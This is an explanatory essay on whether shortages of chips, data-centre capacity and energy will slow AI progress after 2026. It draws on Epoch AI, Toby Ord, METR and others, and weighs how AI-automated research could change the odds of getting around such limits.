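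By late 2026 construction had not slowed that much. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Both rates are below fourfold a year, but the leading developers can increase their own computing faster for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of all AI computing in 2025.

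That reserve could disappear quickly. If the three companies started with a quarter of all AI computing and their share of it came from fourfold growth a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it after about three years. If their computing grew threefold a year, it would take more than seven. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that the total would have to grow faster for the trend to continue. Companies were already spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI equipment and buildings, so faster growth would require dramatic changes in the economy.

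Developers have already been through one delay of this kind, when they temporarily stopped making the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, much bigger with each new model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning computing into better performance, and calls it "a pause, not a halt". Models continued to improve by other means, but someone who looked only at the size of this first stage would have seen a limit.

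### A shortage that raises prices

Developers also need chips to answer users' questions. AI policy expert Lennart Heim explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that larger models need more computing for every answer as well as for training.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips, running a large open model, could generate about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for the very long requests that programming assistants often make. It estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Demand was growing about tenfold a year, while supply grew 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand would catch up in about 18 months even if it started at a fifth of supply.

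Epoch AI expected prices for the best models to rise and most people to move to smaller, cheaper ones, which should soon match today's best. A shortage like this would barely change a forecast of what the best AI system can do, but it could greatly change a forecast of how many people use it. Ord made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. He thought the time when everyone could use the same AI was over, because OpenAI was introducing a subscription that cost ten times as much as the standard one.

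### Slower growth from 2027

Ord also expects costs to slow progress. In a series of essays summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he argues that most recent gains in reasoning came from using more computing for each answer, and that reinforcement learning gives much less improvement than earlier kinds of training for the same increase in computing. AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, but the cost of those tasks may be rising even faster than their length. In February 2026 he wrote in the thread that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", with some gains still to come before then. He added that reinforcement learning improves only some abilities, mainly those where a program can check the result.

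*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that progress would continue even if investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Better algorithms make each unit of computing about three times as productive every year, and better hardware contributes another factor of 1.4. Together, they give a gain of about 4.2 times a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years.

Both may be right. Training computing has recently grown about fivefold a year, and algorithms have added a threefold gain, so combined growth was about fifteenfold a year, or tenfold every ten months or so. If spending levelled off, a tenfold increase would take about 19 months. Progress would then be roughly half as fast, provided that each tenfold increase brings a similar improvement, but this would be far from a cap. The slowdown could be greater if better algorithms depend on larger experiments, as Epoch AI thinks they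 partly do, because the threefold gain would then shrink too.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, by an international panel of experts, considers a wide range of outcomes plausible by 2030. AI progress could level off because resources such as data or energy run short, continue at its current pace, or speed up sharply if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

### AI that speeds up AI research

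If AI systems could do much of the work of AI researchers, they might also find ways around limits sooner. In that case the hazard rate would rise over time, and any rate estimated from past limits would be too low.

If AI doubles the pace of research and the hazard rate doubles with it, the limit that binds in 2028 has a 46 per cent chance of being bypassed within three years, up from 33 per cent, assuming an even split between the two classes. Nearly all the increase comes from the fast class, where the chance rises from 65 to 88 per cent. In the slow class it rises only from 2 to 4 per cent, so someone who thinks the limit resembles old scientific limits has little reason to change their forecast.

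Faster research also doesn't speed up every step of getting around a limit. If working out a new kind of power plant takes a tenth of a project's time, and permits and construction take the rest, doubling the speed of research shortens the project by 5 per cent. A better training method needs much less construction, so AI researchers could probably help more with a shortage of text than with a shortage of electricity.

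There is some evidence that AI is taking over parts of this research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which a system has to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. Claude was also writing most of Anthropic's code. But The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that people at the company couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so their reviews had become the bottleneck.

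Anthropic considered it unlikely that shortages of energy or chips would stall progress, because its curves showed no sign of flattening. But the lack of flattening is weak evidence about a limit that has not yet begun to slow growth. In the example at the start, growth in 2027 is the same whether the 2028 limit turns out to be a cap, a delay or nothing.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This is evidence against a large rise in the hazard rate so far, but if AI made research 1.5 times as fast, the chance of a bypass within three years would still rise from 33 to 41 per cent.

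A speed-up of that size would be hard to measure. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examines Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of its models. METR doubted the company's survey of its staff because it had found in its own research that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast where automated AI research will lead. Most of that evidence comes from what the companies choose to publish.
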